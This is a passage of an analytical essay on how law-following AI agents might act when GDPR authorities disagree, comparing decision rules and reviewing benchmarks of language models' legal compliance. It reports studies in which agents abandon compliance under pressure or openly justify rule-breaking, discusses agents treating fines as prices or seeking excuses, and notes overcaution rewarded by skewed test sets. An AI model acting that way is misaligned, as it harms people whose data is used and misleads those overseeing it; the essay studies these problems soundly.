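Real authorities share guidance and discuss cases, so their errors are not independent and the true figure would be lower. But the rule gives every authority a veto, even one that is wrong and has no support from the others. Until the Court of Justice corrected the Dutch authority, agents throughout Europe following the rule would have treated a purely commercial interest as illegitimate, and the shop in Lyon could not have relied on French guidance to write to its own customers.

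A designer can make this less restrictive by counting only authorities with jurisdiction over the activity, so the Lyon shop would not have to follow the Dutch view. That would not help a company that operates in all thirty countries. The rule also fails in the case of the safety regulator's order, because it leaves the agent with no permitted option.

### Obeying the lead authority

Once a lead authority has issued a final decision through the one-stop-shop, the GDPR requires compliance with it. An agent needs a rule only before then, when the lead authority has a known view but has not made a decision.

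This approach is attractive because it gives the agent one answer. All four actions are available if the chain makes its data decisions in X, but the opt-out is unavailable if it makes them in Y. The chain can therefore make the opt-out available by moving an office from Y to X, even though the riders, their records and the risk to their privacy stay the same. An agent that advised the chain on where to put the office would help choose the authority it later obeyed.

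The Rome judgment on ChatGPT adds to this incentive because it lets a foreign company gain a lead authority of its choice while other authorities' cases are still pending. PPC Land attributes the presence of large American platforms in Dublin to Irish corporate tax, so their location does not show that they sought a lenient regulator. A rule that makes the agent follow the lead authority's provisional views would still give the next company a reason to seek a lenient one.

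The rule also fails when there is no lead authority, and a lead authority's provisional view may not last, as with the Irish draft on Meta's contract. In the battery case, an agent whose lead authority is X could obey the safety regulator, since X allows the opt-out, but it would have to override Y's protection of riders in Y's country.

### Obeying the local authority

Under the remaining rule, the agent does in each country what that country's authority allows. This matches how the GDPR divides powers outside the one-stop-shop. It also keeps mistakes local, so the Dutch error would have stayed in the Netherlands.

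The agent also has more options if it can treat each country separately. With four actions in each of three countries, there are $4^3=64$ combinations, and the authorities accept $4\times3\times3=36$ of them. For example, the chain could use the opt-out in X and Z and ask for consent in Y. If the agent has to do the same thing everywhere, it has only four options, two of which are lawful.

To follow this rule, an agent has to know which country's law applies. Kolt and colleagues suggest it could use live location data, information about the user or the company deploying it, and contracts that specify a jurisdiction. It could then look up that country's rules in a regularly updated database. They also want developers to test whether systems identify the right jurisdiction, which can be difficult when an action affects people elsewhere.

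Collecting location data can reduce privacy. Quad9, a Swiss non-profit, runs a DNS resolver, a service that turns website names into the numerical addresses computers use. It avoids knowing exactly where its users are, partly to comply with the GDPR. So when the French broadcaster Canal+ obtained an order to block pirate sports sites, Quad9 had to block them for users everywhere, which it described as "French law being applied globally". This was a copyright case, but an agent that collects as little personal data as possible would have the same trouble applying the GDPR country by country.

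Training a single model is even harder to divide by country. The bicycle chain could leave out customers in Y who have not agreed, because it knows where it sold each bicycle. A developer that trains on public posts usually cannot do this reliably, since someone in Lyon may write about a friend in Hamburg. Even if the developer sorted the data perfectly, it would still have one model for all countries. A temporary German ban on Meta's training, for example, would not have given Germany a separate model.

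Following the local rule would not satisfy the safety regulator's order either. The chain could obey the order for customers in X and Z, but the order also covers customers in Y.

### What caution costs, and whom it protects

Other DNS resolvers' responses to French blocking orders show what over-compliance can look like. Cisco withdrew its OpenDNS service from all of France in June 2024, according to TorrentFreak's *OpenDNS Suspends Service in France Due to Canal+ Piracy Blocking Order*. TorrentFreak's *EU-Funded DNS Provider Must Block Pirate Sites, French Court Rules* reported that the EU-funded service DNS4EU stayed but blocked the listed sites worldwide, which went further than the order required, and that its parent company, Whalebone, confirmed the global block. In October 2026 Quad9 announced that it would stop serving France on 24 November, according to Mullin's (2026) *French Court's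 Site-Blocking Orders Drive Quad9 Out Of France*.

Mullin, who writes for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group that objects to such orders, points out that Quad9 also protected its users from malicious websites. People in France lost that protection although the order covered only pirated sport. People outside France lost access to sites through DNS4EU because of an order that did not require this. These are copyright cases about one kind of service, so they show how companies may react to a local order but not how often the GDPR has this effect.

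Meta's AI training, which started eleven months late, is an example of delay from the GDPR record. If the Cologne court was right that the training was lawful, Meta might have been able to train during that time. But Meta used part of the delay to improve its safeguards, and the court relied on some of them, so not all of the delay can be attributed to excessive caution.

Kolt and colleagues discuss a possible "alignment tax", the extra burden of building a system that follows the law. They think it could instead be a subsidy if companies prefer agents that keep them out of legal trouble, and they regard the effect on performance as an open empirical question. An agent that obeys every prohibition adds to the burden, because it leaves its owner with refusals that the law did not require.

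The best argument for strictness is that a company that waits can usually start later, but the people affected by its mistake may be unable to undo it. A Facebook user cannot remove their posts from a model already trained on them, and an OVHcloud customer cannot undo the disclosure of their name to the Canadian police. The company also chose the risk and expects to profit from it, which is seldom true of the people whose data it uses.

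This argument is strong for training and disclosure but does not support strictness everywhere. A shop that sends one unwanted letter can correct the mistake by taking the customer off its list. Waiting can also do permanent damage if a business fails before a court rules in its favour, or a battery catches fire before anyone finds the fault. Deleting records may satisfy the strictest privacy authority but destroy evidence that someone else needs.

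A designer could therefore have the agent take irreversible actions only where every authority allows them, and follow the local authority for reversible ones. How likely each authority is to be right also matters. Under this rule, the bicycle chain's agent would ask for consent before training, but it could send an ordinary marketing letter wherever the local authority allowed one. When the safety regulator's order arrived, no action would satisfy everyone. The agent could still store the existing records separately, without training on them or deleting them, and ask a human to take the conflict to the authorities. OVHcloud did something similar when it preserved the data it refused to hand over. Keeping the records would still be a breach if a data protection authority had already ordered the chain to delete them.

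## How should an agent act when it can only estimate what is lawful?

Sometimes no action satisfies every authority, or the only one that does is too burdensome. The agent then has to act on an estimate of what the law requires. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest that agents could base this estimate on a prediction of "what some court(s) will do". This is Holmes's method, but without the motives of his "bad man", who cares about the law only to avoid penalties. The designer still has to decide which court's ruling the agent should predict, and as of what date.

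### Whose verdict to predict

An agent's decision can depend on which body's ruling it tries to predict. In October 2021, an agent might have estimated a 20 per cent chance that the Irish authority would rule against Meta's use of contract as its legal basis for personalised ads, and a 70 per cent chance that the EDPB would. If its designer had let it act whenever the chance was below 50 per cent, it would have shown the ads using the Irish estimate and withheld them using the EDPB estimate.

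The Court of Justice's rulings seem the natural ones for an agent to predict, because they prevail over other readings and also cover past conduct. But few questions reach the Court, so a developer can seldom check the agent's forecasts. Those questions are also ones that somebody thought worth years of litigation, and an agent could predict them well and ordinary ones badly, or the reverse. Authorities decide far more cases, so the developer can test forecasts more often, but an agent trained to match their decisions also learns the authorities' mistakes.

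A workable compromise is to train and test the agent on authorities' decisions and have it adjust its estimate when it sees a reason a higher body would disagree. In the Meta case, the EDPB's 2019 guidelines were such a reason. The agent has to obey orders already in force, whatever it expects a court to say later.

### Fines as prices

Once the agent has an estimate, it needs a rule for acting on it. Let $b$ be the benefit of an action to the company, $p$ the chance of a finding of illegality and $L$ what such a finding would cost, including the fine and the legal fees. Under a price rule, the agent acts when the benefit exceeds the expected cost:

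$$b>pL$$

Under a legality threshold, it acts only when the chance of illegality is below a fixed limit $\tau$, whatever the benefit:

$$p<\tau$$

Suppose a shop could earn 10 by passing its customers' details to an insurer, and a finding of illegality would cost it 90. The price rule allows this if $p$ is below $10/90$, or about 11 per cent. A legality threshold of 10 per cent gives almost the same cutoff. If the agent estimates $p$ at 30 per cent, the expected cost is 27 and both rules forbid it.

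Now the insurer raises its offer to 45, while the customers, the data and the law stay the same. Under the price rule, the agent should go ahead, because 45 is more than 27.

| Benefit $b$ | Price rule acts if $p$ is below | Legality threshold acts if $p$ is below |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 11% | 10% |
| 45 | 50% | 10% |
| 81 | 90% | 10% |
| 100 | No limit | 10% |

When the benefit is 100, the agent acts even if it is certain that the action is illegal. An agent that breaks a rule whenever the benefit is large enough is not following the rule, so it is still an AI henchman. Because the GDPR caps fines at a share of turnover, a sufficiently profitable breach may always be worth the fine.

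The price rule also rewards secrecy. If there is only a one in twenty chance that anyone will challenge the sale, the expected cost falls from 27 to 1.35, and the agent accepts even the first offer. Legislators could multiply the penalty by twenty to bring the expected cost back to 27. Raskolnikov (2017), in *Probabilistic Compliance*, defends this kind of multiplier to offset the chance of escaping detection, but not to offset doubt about what the law means, because the second use would turn a vague standard into an outright ban. Even with a multiplier, the agent still treats the penalty as a price. For a law-following agent, $p$ has to mean the chance that a competent body would find the action unlawful if it examined all the facts, however unlikely that examination is.

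A threshold on legal risk often takes benefits into account indirectly, because the law itself counts them. Suppose the bicycle chain's analysis of charging records would prevent fires. It seems perverse to refuse it at a risk of 11 per cent and allow a trivial mailing at 9. But preventing fires is a weightier interest than selling bicycles, so it strengthens the chain's case in the balancing test for legitimate interests and lowers $p$. A larger payment from an insurer, by contrast, does little for the people whose data is used. Where the law leaves no room for a benefit, an agent that counts it anyway is correcting the law. Some people may want that from an agent, but it is a different proposal from following the law.

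### Where to set the limit

American tax practice already uses limits of this kind. The Tax Adviser, an accounting magazine, explains that under the rules for tax return preparers, a position is "more likely than not" correct if the preparer reasonably concludes that it has a better than 50 per cent chance of being upheld on its merits. "Substantial authority" is a lower standard, and "reasonable basis" is lower still. Wood LLP's *The Uneasy Topic of Tax Opinion* puts them at about 40 per cent and about one in three, respectively. When a lawyer writes that a position "should" succeed, it means a chance of about 60 per cent or more, and "will" means at least 90 per cent.

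By this scale, the one per cent limit that Kolt and colleagues mention is very strict, because even a lawyer's most confident opinion may leave a 10 per cent chance of losing. An agent with that limit would refuse much of what well-advised companies do every day. With a limit of 50 per cent, it would do things that are almost as likely to be illegal as legal. A limit of 10 per cent would still permit breaches, since about nine in every hundred decisions with a 9 per cent risk would be unlawful.

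Commercial pressure is another difficulty. Raskolnikov argues that clients push their lawyers to approve weaker and weaker positions because these cost less, and that advice on a vague rule therefore grows more permissive until the government steps in. Developers would feel the same pressure from customers who dislike refusals. If a developer publishes its limit $\tau$, others can see any increase. They would have more trouble noticing if training on customers' reactions had taught the agent to give lower estimates of $p$.

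### Too much caution and too little

Most economic work on uncertain law assumes that companies follow the price rule. Its best-known result, from *Deterrence and Uncertain Legal Standards* (Craswell and Calfee, 1986), is that uncertainty about a legal standard can make these companies either too careful or not careful enough. *Incentives to Comply with Uncertain Legal Standards* (Calfee and Craswell, 1985), a paper for the US Federal Trade Commission, had already worked through the mathematics.

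Let $x$ be the number of months a company keeps the records of former customers. Keeping them longer brings the company a benefit $B(x)$ and costs other people $L(x)$, for example through leaks. There is a legal limit, but the company learns where it lies only when a court rules. $F(x)$ is the chance that the limit turns out to be shorter than $x$, in which case the company pays for all the harm. Its expected payoff is:

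$$P(x)=B(x)-F(x)L(x)$$

The best period for society, $x^*$, is the one at which an extra month adds as much benefit as harm. If the company is keeping records for exactly that long, the effect of an extra month on its payoff is:

$$P'(x^*)=\big[1-F(x^*)\big]L'(x^*)-F'(x^*)L(x^*)$$

The term before the minus sign is a reason to keep records longer, because the company may never have to pay for the extra harm. The term after it is a reason to delete sooner, because each extra month makes it more likely that the company will have to pay for everything. Uncertainty makes the company careless if the first term is larger and overcautious if the second is.

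Suppose harm grows by 1 each month, the best period is 10 months, and the legal limit is equally likely to lie anywhere between 5 and 15. The formula gives:

$$(1-0.5)\times1-0.1\times10=-0.5$$

The result is negative, so the company deletes its records too early. If the authority examines only one company in five, the chance of paying is a fifth of what it was:

$$(1-0.1)\times1-0.02\times10=0.7$$

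Now it keeps them too long. The legal uncertainty is the same in both cases and is centred on the right answer, so the problem would remain even if courts were unbiased. Calfee and Craswell also show that risk-averse companies lean further towards caution. These numbers would not carry over to the GDPR, because its fines are not designed to equal the harm, but both pressures exist there too.

Raskolnikov objects that for most laws nobody knows $x^*$. For example, nobody has calculated the ideal number of months for a bicycle shop to keep an address. He suggests measuring compliance by the chance that a court would find the conduct lawful, which is $1-p$. With this measure, his simulations, some of which rerun Craswell and Calfee's, give a simpler result: clearer law generally leads companies to take positions that are more likely to be lawful. He grants that the simulations do not prove this.

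In this example, an agent with a legality threshold errs only towards caution. If it accepts at most a 10 per cent chance of exceeding the legal limit, it deletes records after 6 months, whether the authority examines every company or one in five. If a ruling narrowed the range for that limit to between 9 and 11 months, the agent could keep records for 9.2 months, so clearer law would give it more freedom without making it less compliant.

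### One mistake in a thousand shops

Businesses that use copies of one agent can all make the same legal mistake. Suppose a thousand shops face the same question about marketing letters, and each has a 5 per cent chance of getting it wrong. If each consults its own lawyer and the lawyers err independently, about fifty shops break the law. If all the shops use copies of one agent, the average is still fifty, but there is a 95 per cent chance that none breaks the law and a 5 per cent chance that all thousand do.

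A mistake is easier to notice when only some shops make it. If fifty of a thousand shops do something the rest avoid, their competitors and customers have a reason to ask who is right. If all thousand do it, it looks like normal practice. Raskolnikov describes something similar among human lawyers, who often settle on a shared reading of a vague rule and become more confident in it, although no official has clarified the rule. An agent that treats common practice as evidence of legality could make the same error, and the practice it observes might be largely the behavior of its own copies. Asking another copy for a second opinion would not help.

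The thousand breaches would also be harder to deal with, because an authority that could handle fifty complaints might take years over a thousand. But the developer could correct every copy of the agent in one update, which nobody can do with a thousand lawyers. The update would help with future letters, but not with data the agents had already passed on.

A copy in Lyon faces a 5 per cent risk of one unlawful mailing, while the developer faces a 5 per cent risk of a thousand, so the developer is better placed than any single copy to set the limit on risk. A lower limit makes sense for questions that come up across many customers, especially if the harm is permanent. O'Keefe and colleagues, discussing AI in weapons, list a "propensity to systematic error" among the problems that rules for users may be unable to fix and that may have to be dealt with in the design.

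### When a breach is nobody's fault

An agent that keeps to a sensible limit will still sometimes break the law. The GDPR's treatment of such errors depends largely on the Court of Justice of the European Union's judgment in *Deutsche Wohnen SE v Staatsanwaltschaft Berlin* (2023), case C-807/21. Deutsche Wohnen, a property company with about 163,000 homes, kept tenants' tax, health insurance and other records. In 2017 the Berlin authority asked it to erase records it no longer needed, and the company said this was impossible for technical and legal reasons. In 2019 the authority fined it almost €14.4 million.

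The Court of Justice has limited GDPR fines to intentional or negligent breaches. It was answering a Berlin court, which had asked whether an authority can fine a company that was not to blame. The GDPR does not expressly require fault, and the German, Estonian and Norwegian governments had argued that countries could therefore choose to fine without it.

Under this test, an authority can fine a company that "could not be unaware of the infringing nature of its conduct", even if the company did not know that it was breaking the GDPR. Its managers need not have known about the conduct. A company is also responsible for what people do on its behalf in the course of its business. The judgment does not mention AI agents, but a shop probably could not avoid a fine by arguing that its software acted without any employee's knowledge.

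### Amazon's €746 million

The fault requirement had its largest financial effect in Luxembourg. In July 2021 the country's data protection authority, the CNPD, fined Amazon €746 million over its personalised advertising. Amazon appealed, and a lower court upheld the decision on 18 March 2025 (CNPD, 2025). The Administrative Court, which hears appeals, annulled it on 12 March 2026.

PPC Land's *Why Amazon no longer has to pay its €746M GDPR fine* (2026) explains that the CNPD accepted in 2021 that the breaches were unintentional and that Amazon had assessed its own compliance in good faith. The CNPD treated this as a reason for a lower fine but never asked whether Amazon had been negligent. The Court of Justice announced the fault requirement only in December 2023, but its rulings apply retroactively, so the CNPD had misapplied a rule that nobody had yet spelled out. The CNPD was in the same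 position as an agent whose best estimate of the law turns out to be wrong.

The judges also found that the CNPD had not considered whether a milder measure would be enough. The Court of Justice had held in 2024 that authorities need not fine every breach, whereas the CNPD had described fines as "the rule". The Administrative Court could not do the missing analysis itself, because Amazon was entitled to have the authority assess its negligence first.

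The court upheld most of the findings against Amazon. It confirmed that the company could not rely on legitimate interests for this advertising, and had not adequately informed people or respected their rights to see, correct and erase their data. It set aside one finding, on the right to object, because the CNPD had raised it as a separate charge only in its final decision, when Amazon could no longer respond.

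Reuters' *Win for Amazon as Luxembourg court scraps record $854 million privacy fine* (2026) treated the judgment as a victory for the company. The CNPD (2026) said that the court had endorsed its approach "almost in its entirety". Both were right, because Reuters was describing the fine and the CNPD was describing the breach. An agent with a legality threshold would have needed to predict only the breach, and the CNPD and both courts agreed on the central question of legitimate interests. An agent using the price rule would also have had to predict the fine, which stood at €746 million for almost five years before the court scrapped it.

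Amazon may still be fined. In August 2026 the CNPD's president, Tine Larsen, said the authority was preparing a new decision with the other EU authorities. According to RTL Lëtzebuerg's *No Annulatioun vu 746 Milliounen Euro Strof* (2026), they are examining whether Amazon acted negligently or intentionally and which measures would be proportionate. Larsen said it was too early to give a date or an outcome.

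If the authorities find no negligence, Amazon will have an excuse for its conduct between 2018 and 2021, but the conduct will still have been unlawful. A designer could easily write a specification that leads an agent to seek such excuses instead of obeying the law. Under American tax law, Raskolnikov notes, a taxpayer whose position has "substantial authority" pays no penalty if the position fails. Wood LLP estimates that such a position has about a 40 per cent chance of success, so a taxpayer could take a hundred of them and lose sixty without paying a penalty. An agent trained to avoid blame would learn to find similar positions and write a credible memo defending each.

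### Alternatives to guessing

The simplest alternative is to ask a person. O'Keefe and colleagues point out that consulting lawyers on every legal question would make agents far less efficient. Whether asking is worthwhile depends on how much the answer could change what the agent does. The insurer's first offer has a benefit of 10 and a 30 per cent chance of being illegal. The limit is 10 per cent, so without advice the agent refuses. Suppose a lawyer would lower the estimate to 5 per cent in six such cases out of ten and raise it to 67.5 per cent in the other four. The average is still 30 per cent, but the agent can now accept six offers out of ten, so the advice is worth up to 6 per offer on average.

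If the law is unsettled, the lawyer will also say 30 per cent, and the advice won't be worth the fee. Raskolnikov warns that advice can even increase uncertainty. The agent could still ask its owner, but the owner keeps the benefit and so has a strong incentive to say yes. The people an agent consults should therefore be able to change its estimate of $p$, but not the limit its designer set. When a thousand shops use copies of the agent and face the same question, the developer can take it to one good lawyer and divide the bill among them.

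The agent can also begin with a step it can undo. This limits the damage, and under the GDPR authorities consider how long a breach lasted, how many people it affected and what the company did to reduce the harm. But a short or small breach is still unlawful, so a trial mailing to fifty customers lowers $L$ without changing $p$. That makes the price rule easier to satisfy, but not the legality threshold. A smaller step helps a law-following agent only if it avoids the disputed conduct altogether. The agent in Lyon, for example, could draft the letter and set up a way to opt out before it ranks any customers by their spending.

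An agent could also look for a less intrusive method. Amazon had switched to asking users for consent by the time of the final hearing, and according to PPC Land, the court counted this against the claim that it had needed to rely on legitimate interests. An agent can apply the same test before it acts. If asking for consent would serve the purpose as well, it should raise its estimate of $p$ for proceeding without consent.

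The GDPR also lets some companies ask the authority. Under Article 36, a company must consult the authority before it starts processing personal data if its own assessment shows that the processing would pose a high risk to people without measures to reduce that risk. If the authority thinks the plan would break the GDPR, it has eight weeks to give written advice, plus six more for a complex case, and can pause this period while it waits for information. It can also formally warn the company or ban the processing. Few questions qualify for this consultation; the bicycle shop's letter, for example, carries no high risk. The agent also cannot apply in its own name.

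The authority has to reply only if it sees a problem, and under the GDPR's preamble its silence does not prevent it from acting later. How much silence is worth depends on how carefully the authority reads. Suppose the agent starts at 30 per cent, and the authority objects to 80 per cent of unlawful plans and 10 per cent of lawful ones. If it says nothing, the chance of illegality falls to:

$$\frac{0.3\times0.2}{0.3\times0.2+0.7\times0.9}\approx0.09$$

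That is just under the 10 per cent limit. If an overworked authority objects to only 20 per cent of unlawful plans and 2.5 per cent of lawful ones, its silence lowers the estimate only to 26 per cent, and the agent still has to refuse.

Whichever route the agent takes, it should record its reasons before it acts. The GDPR requires companies to be able to show that they comply, and O'Keefe and colleagues add that people can't contest an agent's decision or assign liability for it without knowing why the agent made it. They describe systems that set out a legal argument as a graph, so that a reader can check each step. A company whose agent reconstructs its reasons after a complaint may have the same problem as the CNPD, which could not save its fine by offering better reasons on appeal because the Luxembourg court held that the analysis itself was missing.

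A good record can show that a company took care and still made a mistake, but it can also count against the company. If an agent noted a 30 per cent chance of illegality and went ahead because the insurer had raised its offer, its log would be strong evidence that the company could not have been unaware of the risk.

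## Can current AI models recognise and apply contested law?

An agent that estimates a 30 per cent chance that an action is illegal needs a reason to trust that estimate. Researchers have tested language models on EU law since 2025, and scores range from barely better than guessing to close agreement with legal experts. But none of the tests described below includes a question about whether authorities disagree.

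Kolt and colleagues distinguish two things that tests of this kind can measure: legal capability, such as correctly judging whether a described practice breaks a rule, and whether an agent obeys the law while doing another task. A model could explain consent perfectly in an exam and still mail the whole customer list when a shop owner asks for more sales.

### Judging cases on paper

*Safety Compliance* (Hu, Jing and colleagues, 2025) used the model DeepSeek-V3.1 to invent one permitted and one prohibited case for each chain of provisions in the GDPR and the EU's AI Act. This produced 1,012 GDPR cases and 1,684 AI Act cases, half of them for testing. Guessing would score about 50 per cent. Six general-purpose models, including GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, scored 64 to 66 per cent on the GDPR and 56 to 60 per cent on the AI Act. Training the small model Qwen3-8B on the other half of the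 cases raised its GDPR score from 65 to 77 per cent.

DeepSeek-V3.1 scored only 64 per cent on the GDPR cases it had written, so probably some of the labels are wrong or some cases leave out facts that the verdict depends on. Three doctoral students rated a sample of 50 cases per law highly for fit with the law, coherence and relevance, but these ratings do not show that a lawyer who saw only the facts would reach the same verdict. Part of the gain from training may also come from learning patterns specific to DeepSeek's output.

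The general-purpose models did better on the GDPR's chapter of principles, which contains Article 6, scoring 74 to 87 per cent. Judging by the percentages, that chapter had only 23 test cases. The models scored 58 to 66 per cent on the chapter about cooperation between authorities.

*AIReg-Bench* (Marino, Hunter and colleagues, 2025) tests models on a task closer to professional work. GPT-4.1 mini wrote 120 excerpts of technical documentation for fictional AI systems, for uses such as credit scoring and exam proctoring. Three people with legal training scored each excerpt from 1 to 5 for the probability that the system complied with one article of the AI Act. Ten models then did the same, and the researchers compared their scores with the median human score.

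Gemini 2.5 Pro came within one point of the median expert on all but seven excerpts. Its agreement with the median was 0.86, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. The weakest model, o3-mini, reached 0.62 and was more lenient than the median expert on 54 per cent of the excerpts.

*Do LLMs Fabricate Legal Citations?* (2026) tests more basic knowledge, with questions about the GDPR and Saudi data protection law. Some have false premises, for example that Article 20 of the GDPR governs data breach reporting. Because these questions have plainly wrong answers, they are easy to grade but provide little evidence about how models handle contested law.

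### Obeying the law during a task

Lichkovski, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) wrote 60 harmless requests for *EU-Agent-Bench* and used a language model to expand them to 600. The requests cover data protection, copyright, competition, discrimination, consumer protection and scientific misconduct, and an agent can carry out each one lawfully or unlawfully. The test checks the instructions the agent sends to its software tools against a list of violations, each with a citation to legislation.

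Gemini 2.5 Flash did best of the seven models, acting lawfully in 55.3 per cent of the trials that counted, and Qwen3 14B did worst, with 38.1 per cent. Their margins of error overlap slightly. Size did not help, since the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model outscored the 14- and 32-billion versions.

The researchers also put the relevant legislation into Gemini's instructions and told it to comply, but its score barely changed. O'Keefe and colleagues expect agents to follow the law partly because models can read the statute themselves, but reading it was not enough for Gemini. Developers have since released much stronger models, so these scores don't show what the best agents can do now.

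Several tests from 2026 put AI agents under pressure. *Beyond Goodhart's Law* (2026) turns regulatory texts into small checkable rules and tracks every step an agent takes. Under pressure, agents often kept completing their tasks while their compliance fell sharply, and appeals to authority triggered this most reliably. *Agentic Evaluation of Copyright Law Compliance* (2026) likewise found that agents tend to put the task ahead of US copyright law.

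*Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (2026) found that purchasing agents that broke compliance rules openly justified their actions instead of hiding them. Such violations would be harder to detect where the law is contested, because the agent would always have a respectable justification. In 2021, an agent that relied on contract as its legal basis for running ads could have cited two Vienna courts and the Irish regulator's draft decision.

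### Measuring disagreement about a rule

The most direct work on ambiguity uses a company's rules instead of a statute. He, Nadeem and colleagues (2025), in *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence*, adapted 56 rules from Anthropic's 2023 constitution for Claude and applied them to real conversations between people and a chatbot. An interpreter reads one rule and one conversation and decides whether the chatbot's response complied. If a share $q$ of the interpreters says yes, their disagreement is the entropy:

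$$D=-q\log_2 q-(1-q)\log_2(1-q)$$

It is 0 when everyone agrees and 1 when they split evenly. With twelve interpreters, a single dissenter gives 0.41.

In one experiment, five open language models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families interpreted 56 rules. For 20 of the rules, at least one model dissented in more than half of the conversations. For two rules, one on universal equality and one on desiring "solely" humanity's benefit, at least one model dissented in more than 85 per cent of conversations.

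To reduce this disagreement, He and colleagues borrowed the canons that lawyers use to interpret statutes. Under the omitted-case canon, for instance, a reader should not add what the text leaves out. The researchers wrote twelve such strategies, including a narrow, textualist reading and a broad, purposivist one, and told all five models to use the same one. They tested this on the five rules with the most disagreement, and found that disagreement was highest or nearly the highest when the models were given no strategy. Many strategies helped with a rule against making assumptions about the user, but few helped with the one about humanity's benefit.

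Their other remedy imitates the agencies that turn vague statutes into detailed regulations. Here a single model, Qwen2.5-32B, played twelve interpreters by following each strategy in turn. A smaller model saw conversations on which they had split, proposed ten new wordings of the rule and kept the one that produced the least disagreement. It repeated this until the gains became negligible. In a second version, the researchers trained the smaller model with rewards for agreement and for staying close to the original text. The best revisions gave these results on 5,000 new conversations:

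| Original rule, shortened | Revised rule, shortened | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discourage and oppose torture and slavery | Do not promote or condone them | 0.265 | 0.027 |
| Respect privacy, property and other rights | Do not infringe them | 0.345 | 0.096 |
| Respect freedom of thought and religion | Contain nothing that violates it | 0.317 | 0.051 |
| Minimize overall threats to humanity | Prioritize actions that reduce global risks and harm | 0.413 | 0.033 |
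| Minimize long-term risks for humanity | Prioritize actions that reduce long-term risks | 0.337 | 0.016 |

Disagreement fell by 72 to 95 per cent. Most of the seven people who checked these revisions saw no substantial change in meaning, but the first three replace a duty with a prohibition. A soup recipe does nothing to oppose torture, so interpreters can disagree about whether it breaks the original rule, but it clearly complies with a rule against promoting torture. Much of the new agreement may therefore come from the revised rules being less demanding.

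A developer can rewrite its own rules in this way, but it can't rewrite Article 6 of the GDPR. It could still give every grader the same canon of interpretation, which should make the training labels more uniform. But that canon would not bind the authorities, and the labels could all be wrong in the same way. For example, an agent told to read every permission narrowly might have reached the Dutch authority's view of commercial interests every time.

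The five models disagreed about the equality rule in most conversations, but when Qwen2.5-32B worked through the strategies on its own, its average disagreement never rose above 0.029. A developer who tested only that model would have thought the rule was clear.

### Do the answers change when they should?

A model's verdict ought to change with the law and the facts, and stay put when only the wording changes. Sadhu, Sengupta and colleagues (2026), in *Verdict Without the Rule*, tested whether it changes with the law. They gave five open models cases from 20 areas of regulation and platform policy, including data protection, each with the rule that governed it. The four general-purpose models got 90 to 92 per cent right. The researchers then deleted the rule, swapped it for one from another area, or reversed its obligations by changing "must" to "must not". These are the shares of verdicts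 that changed:

| Model | Rule deleted | Rule swapped | Obligation reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 5.2% | 11.8% | 13.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 6.4% | 7.9% | 6.0% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 6.1% | 9.5% | 8.4% |
| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | 7.6% | 10.3% | 6.5% |
| Llama-Guard-3-8B | 1.4% | 1.5% | 0.9% |

(Llama Guard, a safety filter that the researchers adapted to this task, called almost everything compliant and was right 51 per cent of the time.)

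This doesn't prove that the models ignore rules. In most cases the facts alone seem to have been enough, perhaps because the models had learned similar law in training. Each general-purpose model also had between 94 and 187 cases in which deleting the rule turned a right answer into a wrong one, and in those cases the models did follow the rule closely. But a designer who loads French guidance for Lyon and Belgian guidance for Ghent is relying on the agent to notice when the guidance changes, and the results from Sadhu and colleagues are a reason to check first that it does. Prompts that told models to ground their answer in the rule did not reliably improve accuracy on the cases where verdicts never changed.

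There is less evidence on the effect of wording. After Lichkovski and colleagues expanded their requests, agents used the necessary tool in only about 30 per cent of trials in the worst category. They attribute this to lower-quality requests and to models reacting differently to requests with nearly the same meaning. When Marino and colleagues asked GPT-4o to be "harsh" and "critical", it became less lenient but matched the experts less well on every other measure. Purushothama and colleagues (2025), cited by Sadhu and colleagues, found that models' legal interpretations are unstable across variations of a prompt.

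Repeating the same request can also change the result. *From Regulation to Implementation* (2026) had models draft GDPR documents several times and scored how consistent the drafts were. When given the least context, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 0.51 and GPT-4o 0.49, while the much smaller Qwen-2.5 7B scored 0.92. These scores don't measure accuracy, since a model can repeat the same omission in every draft, and two different drafts can reach the same legal conclusion.

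None of these studies reports how often a model reverses its verdict on the same GDPR facts when someone rewords them. An agent with a legality threshold needs that figure. If the limit is 10 per cent, an estimate that drifts between 9 and 11 turns a yes into a no. An owner who dislikes the no can also ask again. Suppose each new wording has an independent 20 per cent chance of getting a yes. After five attempts, the chance of at least one is:

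$$1-0.8^5\approx0.67$$

### Where the correct answers come from

Every one of these scores depends on an answer key:

| Test | Source of the correct answers | Scores |
|---|---|---|
| Hu and colleagues | The instruction to write a permitted or a prohibited case | 64–66% (GDPR), 56–60% (AI Act) |
| Lichkovski and colleagues | A list of violations that cites legislation | 38–55% lawful |
| Marino and colleagues | The median of three experts | Agreement of 0.62–0.86 |
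| Sadhu and colleagues | Texts about enforcement | 90–92% for general-purpose models |

An answer key with one label per case either leaves out contested cases or takes a side on them. If it leaves them out, a high score shows only that the model knows settled law. *Code-as-Auditor* (2026), which tests models on the GDPR, the AI Act and South Korea's data protection law, copies its Korean labels from one commission's rulings. Its GDPR material includes real court cases. A similar test built in 2021 from Austrian judgments would have marked a model wrong for rejecting Meta's contract argument.

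The GDPR test set in *ContextLens* (2026) has 150 cases labelled "permit" and 478 labelled "prohibit", with no third label. A model that answered "prohibit" every time would score 76 per cent, so a high score may reflect excessive caution rather than legal skill.

Marino and colleagues report that agreement among their experts was 0.651 on a scale where 1 is perfect, which they consider too low for strong conclusions. Much of the disagreement came from two experts, one strict and one lenient, and leaving them out raises the figure to 0.786. The AI Act was also new, and no court had interpreted it.

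The experts disagreed most about a credit scoring case, which they scored 1, 5 and 5. The median is 5, so a model that was sure the system complied would get full marks, while one that answered 3 because lawyers might disagree would be two points off. The experts could also mark a case as difficult, but they seldom did. People who disagree may each find the question easy, which is a reason not to rely on an agent's own sense of difficulty to decide when it should ask a human.

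### A test that keeps the disagreement

A better test would take real case files, cut them off at a date before the final ruling, and ask for the probability that each body would find a breach. Take the file on Meta's contract basis as it stood in September 2021, the month before the Irish draft. The model gives one probability for the Irish draft and another for the EDPB. If $p$ is the forecast and $o$ is 1 for a finding against Meta and 0 otherwise, the penalty for each body is the Brier score:

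$$(p-o)^2$$

The Irish draft accepted the contract basis and the EDPB rejected it, so the penalties would be:

| Forecast of a finding against Meta | Irish draft | EDPB | Average |
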